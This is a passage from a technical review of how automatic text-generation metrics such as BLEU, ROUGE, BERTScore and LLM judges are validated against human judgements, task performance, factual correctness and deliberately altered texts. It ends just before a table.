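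The genre also raises the correlation. German law students learn to state the legal question, define the conditions of the rule, apply them to the facts and draw the conclusion, citing the statute at each step, so two good solutions will share much of this wording. The same researchers also posed short questions on legal principles, which don't call for the full structure. On these, the metrics' correlation with the researchers' model judge was 0.13 to 0.28, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 on the exam cases.

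The solutions also varied widely in quality. Three blind reviewers and the expert who had written each case graded them. Across all four graders, the two solutions from Llama 4 averaged 20 points and the one from DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78. The contract study had no such spread. The weakest models also wrote the shortest solutions, so the metrics may have partly rewarded length. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlations weakened but did not disappear.

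### Whether the text helps its reader

All the studies described so far compare metrics with people's opinions of a text. The sewers judged whether someone could make a garment from the instructions, but nobody tried to make one. Reiter's 2018 review found only one paper that went beyond opinions. Reiter and Belz had noted the same gap in 2009, when they could name only two studies that had compared metrics with how well people did a task.

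Belz and Gatt (2008) examined programs that produce a phrase to pick out an object, such as "the red chair on the left". They measured how long participants took to find the right object and how many mistakes they made. BLEU, ROUGE and several metrics designed for this task did not correlate significantly with either measure. The metrics tended to correlate with one another, and so did the measures of performance. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this pattern suggests that the metrics reflect closeness to what writers produce, while the performance measures reflect a different construct, usefulness to the person looking for the object. Dorr and colleagues (2005) found a weak correlation between ROUGE scores for summaries and how well people performed a task using them.

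Reiter and Belz explain why a text's similarity to a reference can differ from its quality. A reference text records what a writer did, and writers don't always produce what suits their readers best. For example, readers rated SumTime's forecasts above those of professional forecasters.

Human ratings of a text only sometimes match how well it helps people do a task. In an identification task, Gatt, Belz and Kow (2009) found that systems whose phrases people rated as adequate in content led to more correct identifications, and those rated as more fluent led to quicker ones. In neonatal intensive care, Law and colleagues (2005) gave participants either graphs of a baby's clinical data or a written summary. The participants preferred the graphs but were more likely to make the right decision with the text. A metric that agrees with human ratings may therefore also favour the less useful option.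 Reiter and Belz quote a textbook on psychological testing, which warns that "a meaningless [test] which is well correlated with another meaningless [test] remains meaningless".

Task studies also have weaknesses. Performance on the one task studied may not carry over to others. Reiter and Belz give the example of an experiment in which doctors make decisions about a baby from a computer-written summary, away from the ward. The doctors can't see the baby, though in practice seeing the baby is one of their main sources of information. Asking doctors how useful they think a summary would be might reveal as much about its value on the ward as the experiment does.

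Cost is the other obstacle. Reiter and colleagues tested a program that wrote personalised letters to help people give up smoking by sending letters to 2,000 smokers and counting how many in each group quit. The trial cost £75,000 and took 20 months. Two later studies, of reports for hospital staff and for adults taking literacy tests, cost about £20,000 each. Experiments in which people identify objects from phrases cost under £1,000 each, which may be why they provide the best evidence on metrics and task performance.

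People are also harder to recruit for validating a metric than for testing a product. Reiter and his colleagues recruited 72 people in a few weeks to evaluate SumTime's forecasts, but Reiter and Belz needed several months to recruit 23 to test whether BLEU agreed with forecast readers.

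## Whether similarity to a reference shows that a text is true

Researchers who call a text accurate may have checked it against its source document, a reference text or facts about the world. These checks can give different results, so each needs its own name.

- Source faithfulness means that the text contains no claim that its input document does not support. A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London never gives the year of the election. A summary that dates it to 2016 is unfaithful to the source, although the date is right.
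- Reference faithfulness means that the text contains no claim that the reference does not support. Suppose a quiz asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The answer "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" is unfaithful to the reference, which does not mention Victoria.
- Factual correctness means that the text contains no false claim about the world. "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" is factually correct, and "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" is not.

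BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore usually compare a text with a reference, so of these qualities, reference faithfulness is the closest to what they compute. They measure even that poorly, as the missing "not" in the drug-trial example showed. Taking a high score as evidence of source faithfulness also assumes that the reference is faithful to the source, while taking a low score as evidence of falsehood assumes that the reference contains every true thing a good text might include. Neither assumption holds in the datasets that researchers use most.

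### Summaries of news articles

The Goldsmith article comes from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles that uses each journalist's one-sentence introduction as the reference summary. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to read 500 of the articles and mark every passage in a summary that the article did not support, with three annotators judging each summary. For each of four programs, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained unsupported material, as did 77% of the journalists' sentences. Journalists add background they know, and the reference for the Goldsmith article includes "2016".

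The annotators then checked the programs' unsupported claims using Wikipedia and web searches, and found that most were false. For BERTS2S, the best of the four programs, 27% of the summaries were faithful to the article, and another 8% were unfaithful but judged true by all three annotators. The remaining 65% were neither faithful nor judged true by all three.

ROUGE did little to expose these errors. One program wrote in a summary that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor, getting the party, first name and result wrong. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above BERTS2S's average of 38.4 over the 500 articles. This fits Deutsch and Roth's finding that ROUGE mostly reflects a shared topic.

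Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected judgements of 2,250 machine summaries from XSum and the CNN/DailyMail dataset. They treated the article as the truth, so their study concerns faithfulness to the source. They noted that pooling datasets and programs can make a metric look better than it is. In their data, 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error, against 43% of those from CNN/DailyMail, so any score that tends to be lower on XSum will seem to detect errors. They therefore used partial correlations, which control for program and dataset, to measure how well a metric separates faithful from unfaithful summaries by the same program on the same dataset. For BLEU and the versions of ROUGE, that correlation was between 0.10 and 0.14.

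ROUGE-L was most sensitive to material from outside the article, but its correlation was negative for errors within a statement, such as the wrong person, verb or date. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of a summary in which the American regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine that it had in fact approved. Only one verb is wrong in that summary, whereas invented material usually adds several words that are not in the reference.

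In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) compared each text with its source instead of a reference. They used 11 collections of summaries, dialogue replies, fact-checking claims and paraphrases, which people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. They deliberately did not assess whether the claims were true in the world. They evaluated each metric by its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so chance is 50%.

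Word overlap with the source averaged 63.8%. It scored 51.1% on PAWS, where many of the inconsistent sentences merely swap words, such as exchanging the producer and the drummer of a record. It scored 86.4% on a collection of dialogue replies, because the unsupported replies there shared few words with the source.

All three studies included an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The first three columns of figures below are correlations with human judgement, and the last is AUROC averaged over nine of the 11 collections.

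| Score | 500 BBC articles, support in the article | 500 BBC articles, factual correctness | 2,250 news summaries, support in the article | Mixed collections, support in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 63.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 | 0.27 | 71.4% |
| Entailment model | 0.431 | 0.264 | 0.20 | 81.5% |

(Word overlap is ROUGE-1 in the first three columns and a plain count of shared words in the last. BERTScore is the precision version in the last two.)

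BERTScore's better results on the 2,250 summaries may have little to do with its formula, because Pagnoni and colleagues used it to compare summaries with the article, while they used ROUGE and BLEU to compare them with the reference. Its lead over the entailment model also depends on the statistic. By rank correlation, the entailment model scored higher, at 0.30 to BERTScore's 0.24.

Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment model to choose summaries. For each article, they took whichever of the four programs' summaries the model judged most likely to follow from the article. Compared with always using BERTS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9, so a researcher who went by ROUGE would have rejected the more faithful set. ROUGE-1 fell partly because the other three programs had lower ROUGE scores to begin with. Entailment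 also has a weakness, since a program that copied the first sentence of every article would pass perfectly.

These studies are dated, since their summaries came from programs that confused names and invented election results. Their human labels also contain mistakes. Honovich and colleagues rechecked 100 randomly chosen examples and found 10 with the wrong label. Still, there is little reason to expect overlap scores to do better on current models, because one wrong figure in a fluent text is the kind of error that ROUGE-L missed in 2021.

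### ROUGE cut-offs as labels

Researchers have since used ROUGE to decide which answers count as hallucinations. Hallucination detectors are programs that estimate whether a language model has made up an answer. Many do this without checking any outside source. One kind asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled right or wrong, and labelling thousands by hand is expensive. So they have a model answer questions from a quiz dataset with short reference answers, and label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference passes a cut-off.

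Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list four detector papers from 2024 that worked this way. One used a cut-off of 0.3 and three used 0.5, some with other rules as well, such as the similarity of sentence vectors.

The arithmetic of ROUGE-L makes these cut-offs a limit on length. Suppose the reference has $r$ words and an answer of $n$ words contains all of them in order. Its F1 is then $2r/(n+r)$, which reaches a cut-off $\tau$ only if

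$$n \le \left(\frac{2}{\tau} - 1\right) r$$

At a cut-off of 0.3, the answer can be at most 5.7 times as long as the reference, and at 0.5 at most three times as long. If the reference is one word, the answer can therefore have at most five words at 0.3 and three at 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which a correct answer scores lower on ROUGE-L than a wrong one. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication. The reference is "1813", so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination at a cut-off of 0.3. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, the model answered "23 episodes". The reference is "24 episodes", so the answer shares one word of two and scores 0.5. That passes a cut-off of 0.3, and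 also a cut-off of 0.5 if a score equal to the cut-off passes.

### Checking the labels against people

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to real Google search questions from the NQ-Open dataset. The researchers compared these labels with those from ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and from GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
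|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision here is the share of flagged answers that people also judged wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the labeller flagged. With 200 answers, these rates fit only one set of counts. People judged 70 answers wrong and 130 correct. ROUGE flagged 67 of the wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones. The model judge also flagged 67 of the wrong answers but only 24 of the correct ones.

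Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its own observed proportions. ROUGE's labels matched the human labels on 97 of the 200 answers, or 48.5%. Random labelling would have given 40%, so kappa is 0.085/0.6, or 0.14.

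Janiak and colleagues picked the answers to study cases in which ROUGE and the model judge disagreed, so the table does not show ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers. This selection makes disagreements unusually common and probably exaggerates the number of correct answers that ROUGE flagged.

The researchers' figures for whole datasets do not have this problem, but they compare ROUGE with the model judge rather than with people. When the prompt only asked Mistral to be brief, its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt changed these figures to 20.9% and 35.8%. With the same five examples, Llama 3.1's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.7% by ROUGE and 69.4% by the judge. The examples led the models to reply in the format of the references, so much of the gap between ROUGE and the judge without them came from format rather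 than knowledge.

Mislabelled answers change how well the detectors appear to work. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on the answers Mistral generated for NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt. AUROC here is the probability that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher warning score than a correct one.

| Detector | What it uses | Labels from ROUGE-L | Labels from the model judge |
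|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | spread of the model's internal activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | consistency of activations across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length | number of words in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Answer length is the best detector in the table by the ROUGE labels. This follows from the ROUGE-L formula, which gives nearly every long answer a failing score, so a detector that responds to length will predict the labels well. On Mistral's answers, length correlated at 0.80 with eRank and 0.89 with Eigenscore. Using the judge's labels instead changes the detectors' ranking as well as their scores, and semantic entropy moves from last in the table to first. When the researchers repeated the sentences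 in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Replacing ROUGE's labels with the judge's did not always lower AUROC. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. Used as a continuous score, ROUGE-L also separated the answers that the judge called correct from the others fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, better than BLEU or BERTScore. Much of the loss therefore came from applying one fixed cut-off to answers of very different lengths.

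The judge's labels don't measure truth either, because GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer matched the reference in meaning. Both the judge and the human annotators also counted a refusal to answer as a hallucination, although a refusal contains no false claim. Janiak and colleagues thus show that ROUGE is a poor substitute for a judgement of whether an answer matches the reference, but they do not show how such a judgement relates to factual correctness.

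### Two criteria behind one label

Valjakka and colleagues took up that question by writing the two criteria out formally. Let $a$ be an answer, $R$ the set of reference answers and $c$ a single claim in $a$. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts it. A label of 1 marks a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

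$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and false}$$

In both cases the label is otherwise 0. The difference lies in claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Reference faithfulness treats all of them as hallucinations, while factual correctness asks whether they are true. For the question about the River Yarra, with the reference "Melbourne", the criteria give these labels:

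| Answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |

The criteria disagree only when a correct answer includes an added true detail. This case matters because chatbots often add details. One model in the study, for example, answered the Yarra question and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

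To find out which criterion automatic labels follow, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, first comparing each answer with the reference, then consulting Wikipedia or the web when the reference was not enough to judge a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them (kappa = 0.81).

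The table gives each automatic labeller's kappa with the first annotator, separately for the answers of each model.

| Labeller | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| Strict entailment | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt for reference faithfulness | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt for factual correctness | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 |
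| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt for reference faithfulness | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt for factual correctness | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 |

The test favoured ROUGE-L and BERTScore, because the researchers chose each cut-off to agree as well as possible with the human labels on two thirds of the answers, then applied it to the remaining third. For ROUGE-L, the best cut-offs were about 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 in the detector papers. They were this low because ROUGE-L falls as an answer gets longer than its reference. A sample of the correct answers averaged 48 words, and an answer of that length that contains a one-word reference scores 2/49, or about 0.04.

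Lowering the cut-off rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones, because an answer then needs to share only a word or two with the reference to pass. ROUGE-L missed 68 of the 134 hallucinations in Llama's answers and still flagged 25 correct answers. No single cut-off can accept long correct answers and reject long wrong ones on the same subject, because both share a little vocabulary with the reference.

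Strict entailment failed in the opposite direction. The researchers used an entailment model to estimate the probability that the answer follows from the reference, and counted the answer as a hallucination if that probability was below 0.5. This method flagged 155 of Llama's 166 correct answers and missed one hallucination. A closely related model had been among the best metrics in *TRUE*, where it compared a text with the full source that the text was supposed to follow. In this study, the model compared a paragraph with a reference of a few words. The method applied the reference-faithfulness criterion almost literally, and nearly every answer from these models contains something that a reference such as "Melbourne" does not entail.

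### What changes when the prompt names the other quality

The same choice of criterion arises when a language model does the labelling. Valjakka and colleagues wrote one prompt that defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and forbids outside knowledge. A second prompt defines it as a contradiction or a false specific detail, and does not count a claim as a contradiction just because it is missing from the reference. On Llama's answers, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human annotator rose from 0.31 with the first prompt to 0.78 with the second. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 20 correct answers instead of 110, but missed 13 hallucinations instead of 1.

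With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 was almost useless as a judge of factual correctness on Mistral's answers, flagging 144 of the 147 correct ones. The model could judge these answers, since it reached a kappa of 0.62 on them when the prompt asked for the quality that the annotator had judged.

The second prompt was also much longer and included a decision tree, so the improvement might have come from the extra guidance. To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote a long version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

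| Prompt | Short | Long, with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa by 0.31 for the short prompts and 0.43 for the long ones. Making the correctness prompt longer raised kappa by only 0.025, and making the faithfulness prompt longer lowered it. The improvement is therefore explained by the wording of the criterion rather than the prompt's length. However, the faithfulness prompts also forbid outside knowledge, which a judge needs to check an added detail. This difference is hard to separate from the criterion, because nobody can tell whether a claim is true from a reference that does not mention it.

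Unlike GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the annotator under both prompts, so it must have let many true additions pass even when the prompt's definition excluded them. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differ. When Llama-3-8B judged Mistral's answers, the correctness prompt made it worse. It missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations, and its kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.22. It had passed a simple check of six invented cases, one for each branch of the instructions, but this did not mean it could apply the rule to real answers.

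The prompt experiments show that the criterion matters, but they don't show that added details are the reason. To test that directly, the researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had judged correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core by deleting words only. People checked that the core answer had survived and rejected two cases. The average length of the remaining 138 answers fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers as hallucinations and 32 of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went from accepted to flagged.

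Added material therefore accounts for more than half of these false alarms. Besides factual detail, the models added general advice and remarks about being an AI. The experiment cannot separate the effect of true details from that of padding, or of length in general. The 32 alarms that remained after the cuts must have some other explanation.

Length also reduced agreement when the prompt named the right criterion. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them in TruthfulQA. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones. ROUGE-L's kappa was 0.45 and 0.25. The second annotator's agreement with the first also fell, from 0.83 to 0.75, but that comparison included only 87 truncated answers, so the drop could be chance. A long answer contains more claims, and one false claim is enough to make the whole answer a hallucination.

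Valjakka and colleagues name several limits to their study. It covers only English quiz questions with short references, and all the answers came from small models. Larger models would probably make fewer errors, and longer references would leave fewer true details unsupported, so the gap between the criteria could be smaller or larger elsewhere. The main results rely on a single annotator's labels, and there was no procedure for settling disagreements. The annotators did not record how often they had to look beyond the reference, so the study cannot show how often the reference was insufficient.

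The human labels also cover only factual correctness. When GPT-5.4 is prompted to judge faithfulness to the reference and rejects "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria", it follows its instructions but is wrong about factual correctness. Faithfulness to the source is often what matters for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents, and there an unsupported addition is a fault even if it is true. How well the stricter prompt measures faithfulness to the reference is unknown, because nobody labelled these 900 answers for it.

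## Experiments that alter texts and watch the score

Comparing scores with human labels shows whether the two agree on the texts that systems produced, but not why. A summary with a wrong date may also be longer than the others or come from a weaker system, and any of these differences could lower its score. Researchers can isolate one cause by changing a text in a single known way and scoring both versions against the same reference. If the versions differ only by a negation, the negation explains any difference between their scores. Valjakka and colleagues did something similar when they cut the added details out of correct answers. This method also doesn't require people to rate every text, because the researchers know which version is worse.

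How a score should respond to a change in the text depends on the quality it is meant to measure. The examples below come from the 34 templates for such changes in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021).

| Change | Example | Score for adequacy | Score for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It will rain on Monday" becomes "It will not rain on Monday" | should fall | should stay |
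| Swapped name | "Phillips was a child prodigy" becomes "James was a child prodigy" | should fall | should stay |
| Swapped number | "born in 1990" becomes "born in 1950" | should fall | should stay |
| Dropped content | "playing with a red ball" becomes "playing with a" | should fall | should fall |
| Shuffled words | "We play badminton every evening" becomes "We badminton every evening play" | should stay | should fall |
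| Harmless paraphrase | "The mangoes are delicious" becomes "The mangoes are tasty" | should stay | should stay |

A score that falls in every row, including the last, measures closeness of wording.

### Common words and important words

In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) altered captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. They treated the first caption of each photograph as a system's output and scored it against the other four. Then they replaced every occurrence of one word with a placeholder or a wrong word and rescored the captions.

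| Change to the captions | Share of words changed | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.95 | 24.41 | 47.4 | 0.551 |
| "people" replaced by a placeholder | 0.61% | 19.53 | 24.24 | 47.0 | 0.547 |
| "woman" replaced by "man" | 0.54% | 19.63 | 24.15 | 47.0 | 0.549 |
| "a" replaced by a placeholder | 16.7% | 9.20 | 20.03 | 34.8 | 0.480 |
| Random content words replaced by a placeholder | 16.7% | 13.63 | 19.58 | 41.7 | 0.413 |

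Removing the word "a" from captions hardly affects their meaning, but it lowered their BLEU score by more than half. Calling every woman a man lowered the score by 0.3 points. If captions have about ten words, that change made roughly one caption in twenty wrong.

BLEU lost between 0.6 and 0.7 points for each 1% of words changed, whether the word was "people", "woman" or "a", which suggests that it doesn't penalize changes to "a" especially heavily. The drop for "a" was large because "a" is 27 times as common as "people". BLEU and ROUGE-L also fell less when the same number of content words disappeared. METEOR and BERTScore fell more, so on this test these two newer metrics do give more weight to words that carry meaning.

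Harmless variation in captions changed BLEU far more than naming the wrong sex did. On the same photographs, a strong captioning model's captions averaged 30.3 BLEU against the human references, while captions written by people averaged 19.5. A developer who saw BLEU rise by a point could not tell whether the captions had become more accurate or had moved closer to the usual phrasing.

Caglayan and colleagues searched the training captions of several datasets for the single sentence that would score highest if a system gave it as the caption for every input. On the short-video dataset MSVD, the sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6 on BLEU, against 47.9 for the best system, and 23.4 on METEOR, close to the 24.3 of a genuine captioning system from 2015. Each MSVD video has up to 41 reference captions, so a bland sentence will nearly always match something. On CIDEr, a captioning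 metric that gives little weight to phrases common to many captions, the sentence scored only 0.15, against 0.78 for the best system.

### Small errors in nearly identical sentences

Sai and colleagues compared the fall in a metric's score with the fall in people's judgement. Fifteen computer science graduates looked at each template and said, from 0 to 10, how badly such a change damages a sentence. If $h$ and $h'$ are the human scores before and after the change, and $f$ and $f'$ the metric's scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1, the deviation is

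$$s = (h' - h) - (f' - f)$$

Suppose people rate the damage from a negation at 9 out of 10, and a metric drops from 1.00 to 0.98. Then $s$ is −0.9 + 0.02 = −0.88, so the score reflects almost none of the damage.

In a comparison of 25 metrics across six tasks, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings. But all three differed substantially from human judgments on translations with an added negation, an antonym, or a changed name or number. When the words were shuffled, BLEURT and MoverScore fell by about the right amount, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore handled a change from "2 hours" to "two hours" better than BLEURT. In dialogue, no metric gave an appropriately low score to a stock reply such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?".

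Two features of the method make these results harder to interpret. The graduates judged each template once, not each altered sentence, so dropping a trivial phrase gets the same human penalty as dropping a vital one. The deviation also depends on the metric's scale. If a metric gives unrelated sentences 0.8, its score can never fall by 0.9, however well it ranks texts by quality.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, avoided the problem of scale by comparing only the order of scores. They took German sentences with two correct English translations and at least one faulty one, used one correct translation as the reference, and checked whether the other scored higher than the faulty ones. BERTScore ranked 75.5% of cases correctly and BLEU 36.2%. BLEU did no better than guessing, which would succeed about 38% of the time because 71% of cases had two faulty translations.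 Some of BLEU's failures are probably ties at zero, since a correct translation as short as "I focused" contains no four-word sequence to match.

BERTScore's mistakes mostly involved small words. It was right in every case where the faulty translation used the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, but in only 43% of cases where the error was in function words, as in "You're crazy, are not you?" for "You're crazy, aren't you?". Some categories had as few as five examples, so the individual percentages are rough.

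Their second dataset pairs each raw machine translation with a human-corrected version and an independent human translation, so the same errors can be tested against two references.

| Reference | Correct candidate | Faulty candidate | How often BERTScore ranks the correct one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent translation | Corrected machine translation | Raw machine translation | 97–100%, depending on the type of error |
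| Corrected machine translation | Independent translation | Raw machine translation | 44–50%, or 73% if a word was left untranslated |

In one example, the raw translation omits "who", so a statement about women in Burkina Faso who are branded as witches becomes one about women there in general. The raw translation differs from the corrected version by only a few words, while a good independent translation differs by many. BLEU failed even more often, with less than 13% correct in every category of the harder test. WMT's 2026 references have the same problem where they are corrected machine translations.

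The same result helps explain why correlations fall when researchers remove the worst systems. BERTScore can easily separate very different translations, but two good systems may differ by only a few small errors, which affect the score less than differences in style do. Hanna and Bojar therefore suggest that BERTScore is better suited to comparing widely differing systems than closely related ones.

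They were more positive about a third test, which used learners' English. They corrected some of a sentence's errors and left others. BERTScore gave the faulty version a lower average than the fully corrected one at every number of errors. The gap was 0.009 with one error, 0.019 with three and 0.009 again with five. Each figure comes from a different set of sentences, so the test shows that BERTScore detects grammatical errors on average, but gives only weak evidence that the score reflects how many there are.

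### Cut-off summaries

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts by increasing amounts. A metric passed if its score fell at each step. Most metrics passed most tests, but many failed when the researchers cut words off the end of a summary. The metrics that failed included BERTScore, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and some versions of COMET and BARTScore.

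BERTScore's precision rose as more of the summary's ending was removed, which offset the fall in recall and kept F1 from dropping. He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article agree more in their openings than in their endings, so the remaining text matches the references better. The same effect may explain why recall and precision differed so much in how well they agreed with Fabbri et al.'s consistency ratings. He et al. advise reporting precision, recall and F1 together or giving recall more weight.

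Other failures came from how a particular metric uses its language model:

- UniEval asks a model yes-or-no questions about a summary, such as whether it is coherent. A text that only asserted its own coherence, consistency and relevance got 0.905, while real summaries averaged 0.864. ROUGE-L exposed the trick easily, with 0.126 against 0.286.
- MAUVE compares a collection of machine texts with human ones, using the model's vector for the last token of each text. When the researchers replaced ten tokens with random ones at the start of each text, the score fell by 1.3%. The same damage at the end lowered it by 99.4%.
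- GPT-2's perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable, rated random strings of common four-word phrases as better than real Wikipedia paragraphs.

BLEU passed every translation test in the study, although He and colleagues point out that it correlates less well with human ratings than the newer metrics do. Both findings can hold because every test damaged a text, and nearly any change to a text lowers its BLEU score. Harmless paraphrases lower it too, which is the fault that matters most in practice, and a test that included them would have revealed it.

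The researchers acknowledge that artificial damage does not cover real errors well. Current systems seldom leave out articles or jumble their sentences, so a metric's failure on those tests may not matter to a developer. Truncation is more realistic, since length limits can cut off chatbots' answers, as in Valjakka and colleagues' study.

### Errors that only the source text reveals

A challenge set is a permanent collection of such test cases. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a challenge set for translation, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of accuracy problem. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and a metric succeeds if it scores the good one higher. Many of the good translations also contain errors, but fewer or milder ones, to make the comparison more realistic.

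In some examples, the reference is deliberately ambiguous. The German source says that the manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker, but the English reference says only "the baker". The candidates, "the female baker" and "the male baker", each add one word that the reference lacks, so BLEU and ROUGE give them the same score. A metric can score the correct candidate higher only by using the German sentence. In another example, the reference translates "Brühe" (broth) as "stock", and the candidates have "vegetable stock" and "penny stock".

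To create omissions, the researchers removed a phrase from the source sentence, translated the full and shortened versions with the same program, and kept pairs in which the shorter translation was the longer one with words deleted. The incorrect translation is therefore fluent, as a current system's omission would be, which makes this a fairer test than deleting words at random.

After testing the metrics in WMT's 2022 campaign on a challenge set, Amrhein and colleagues recommended combining metrics with different strengths and giving more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) ran the same set on the next year's entries and found no clear winner. Changes in performance between the 2022 and 2023 versions of the same metrics varied widely, so an update that raises a metric's correlation with human ratings does not guarantee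 better detection of accuracy errors. Partly for this reason, the set includes easy cases, which can reveal when a metric has become worse at something it used to handle.

### Letting a language model do the damage

Writing templates or choosing examples by hand takes time, so recent work has given the job to language models. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, had a model think up ways to make the outputs for a given task worse and apply them. They also made harmless versions, with edits such as rephrasing and synonyms. If a metric gives text $i$ the score $s_i$, its worsened version $s_i^{-}$ and its harmless version $s_i^{=}$, then over $N$ texts

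$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{-} < s_i\right], \qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i - s_i^{=}\right|$$

Sensitivity is the share of texts that score lower after being made worse, and stability is high when harmless edits barely change the score. A metric needs both, because one that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable but have zero sensitivity.

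Ryan and colleagues present the pair as a measure of construct validity, modelled on convergent and discriminant evidence. This claims too much, because a text can get worse in several ways at once. If the model makes a travel plan less accurate, less readable and less complete, a score for any of these qualities should fall. Discriminant evidence would require damaging one quality alone and checking that scores for the others do not change, as Sai and colleagues try to do with their templates.

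Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether artificial damage to texts ranks metrics in the same order as human ratings of real outputs. They had three open models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a faithful paraphrase to severe hallucination. They correlated each metric's scores with the level of damage, and separately with existing human ratings of real systems' outputs. The Spearman correlation between the two resulting lists of correlations shows how far the artificial test can replace the human one. The table gives its range over the three models and two kinds of prompt.

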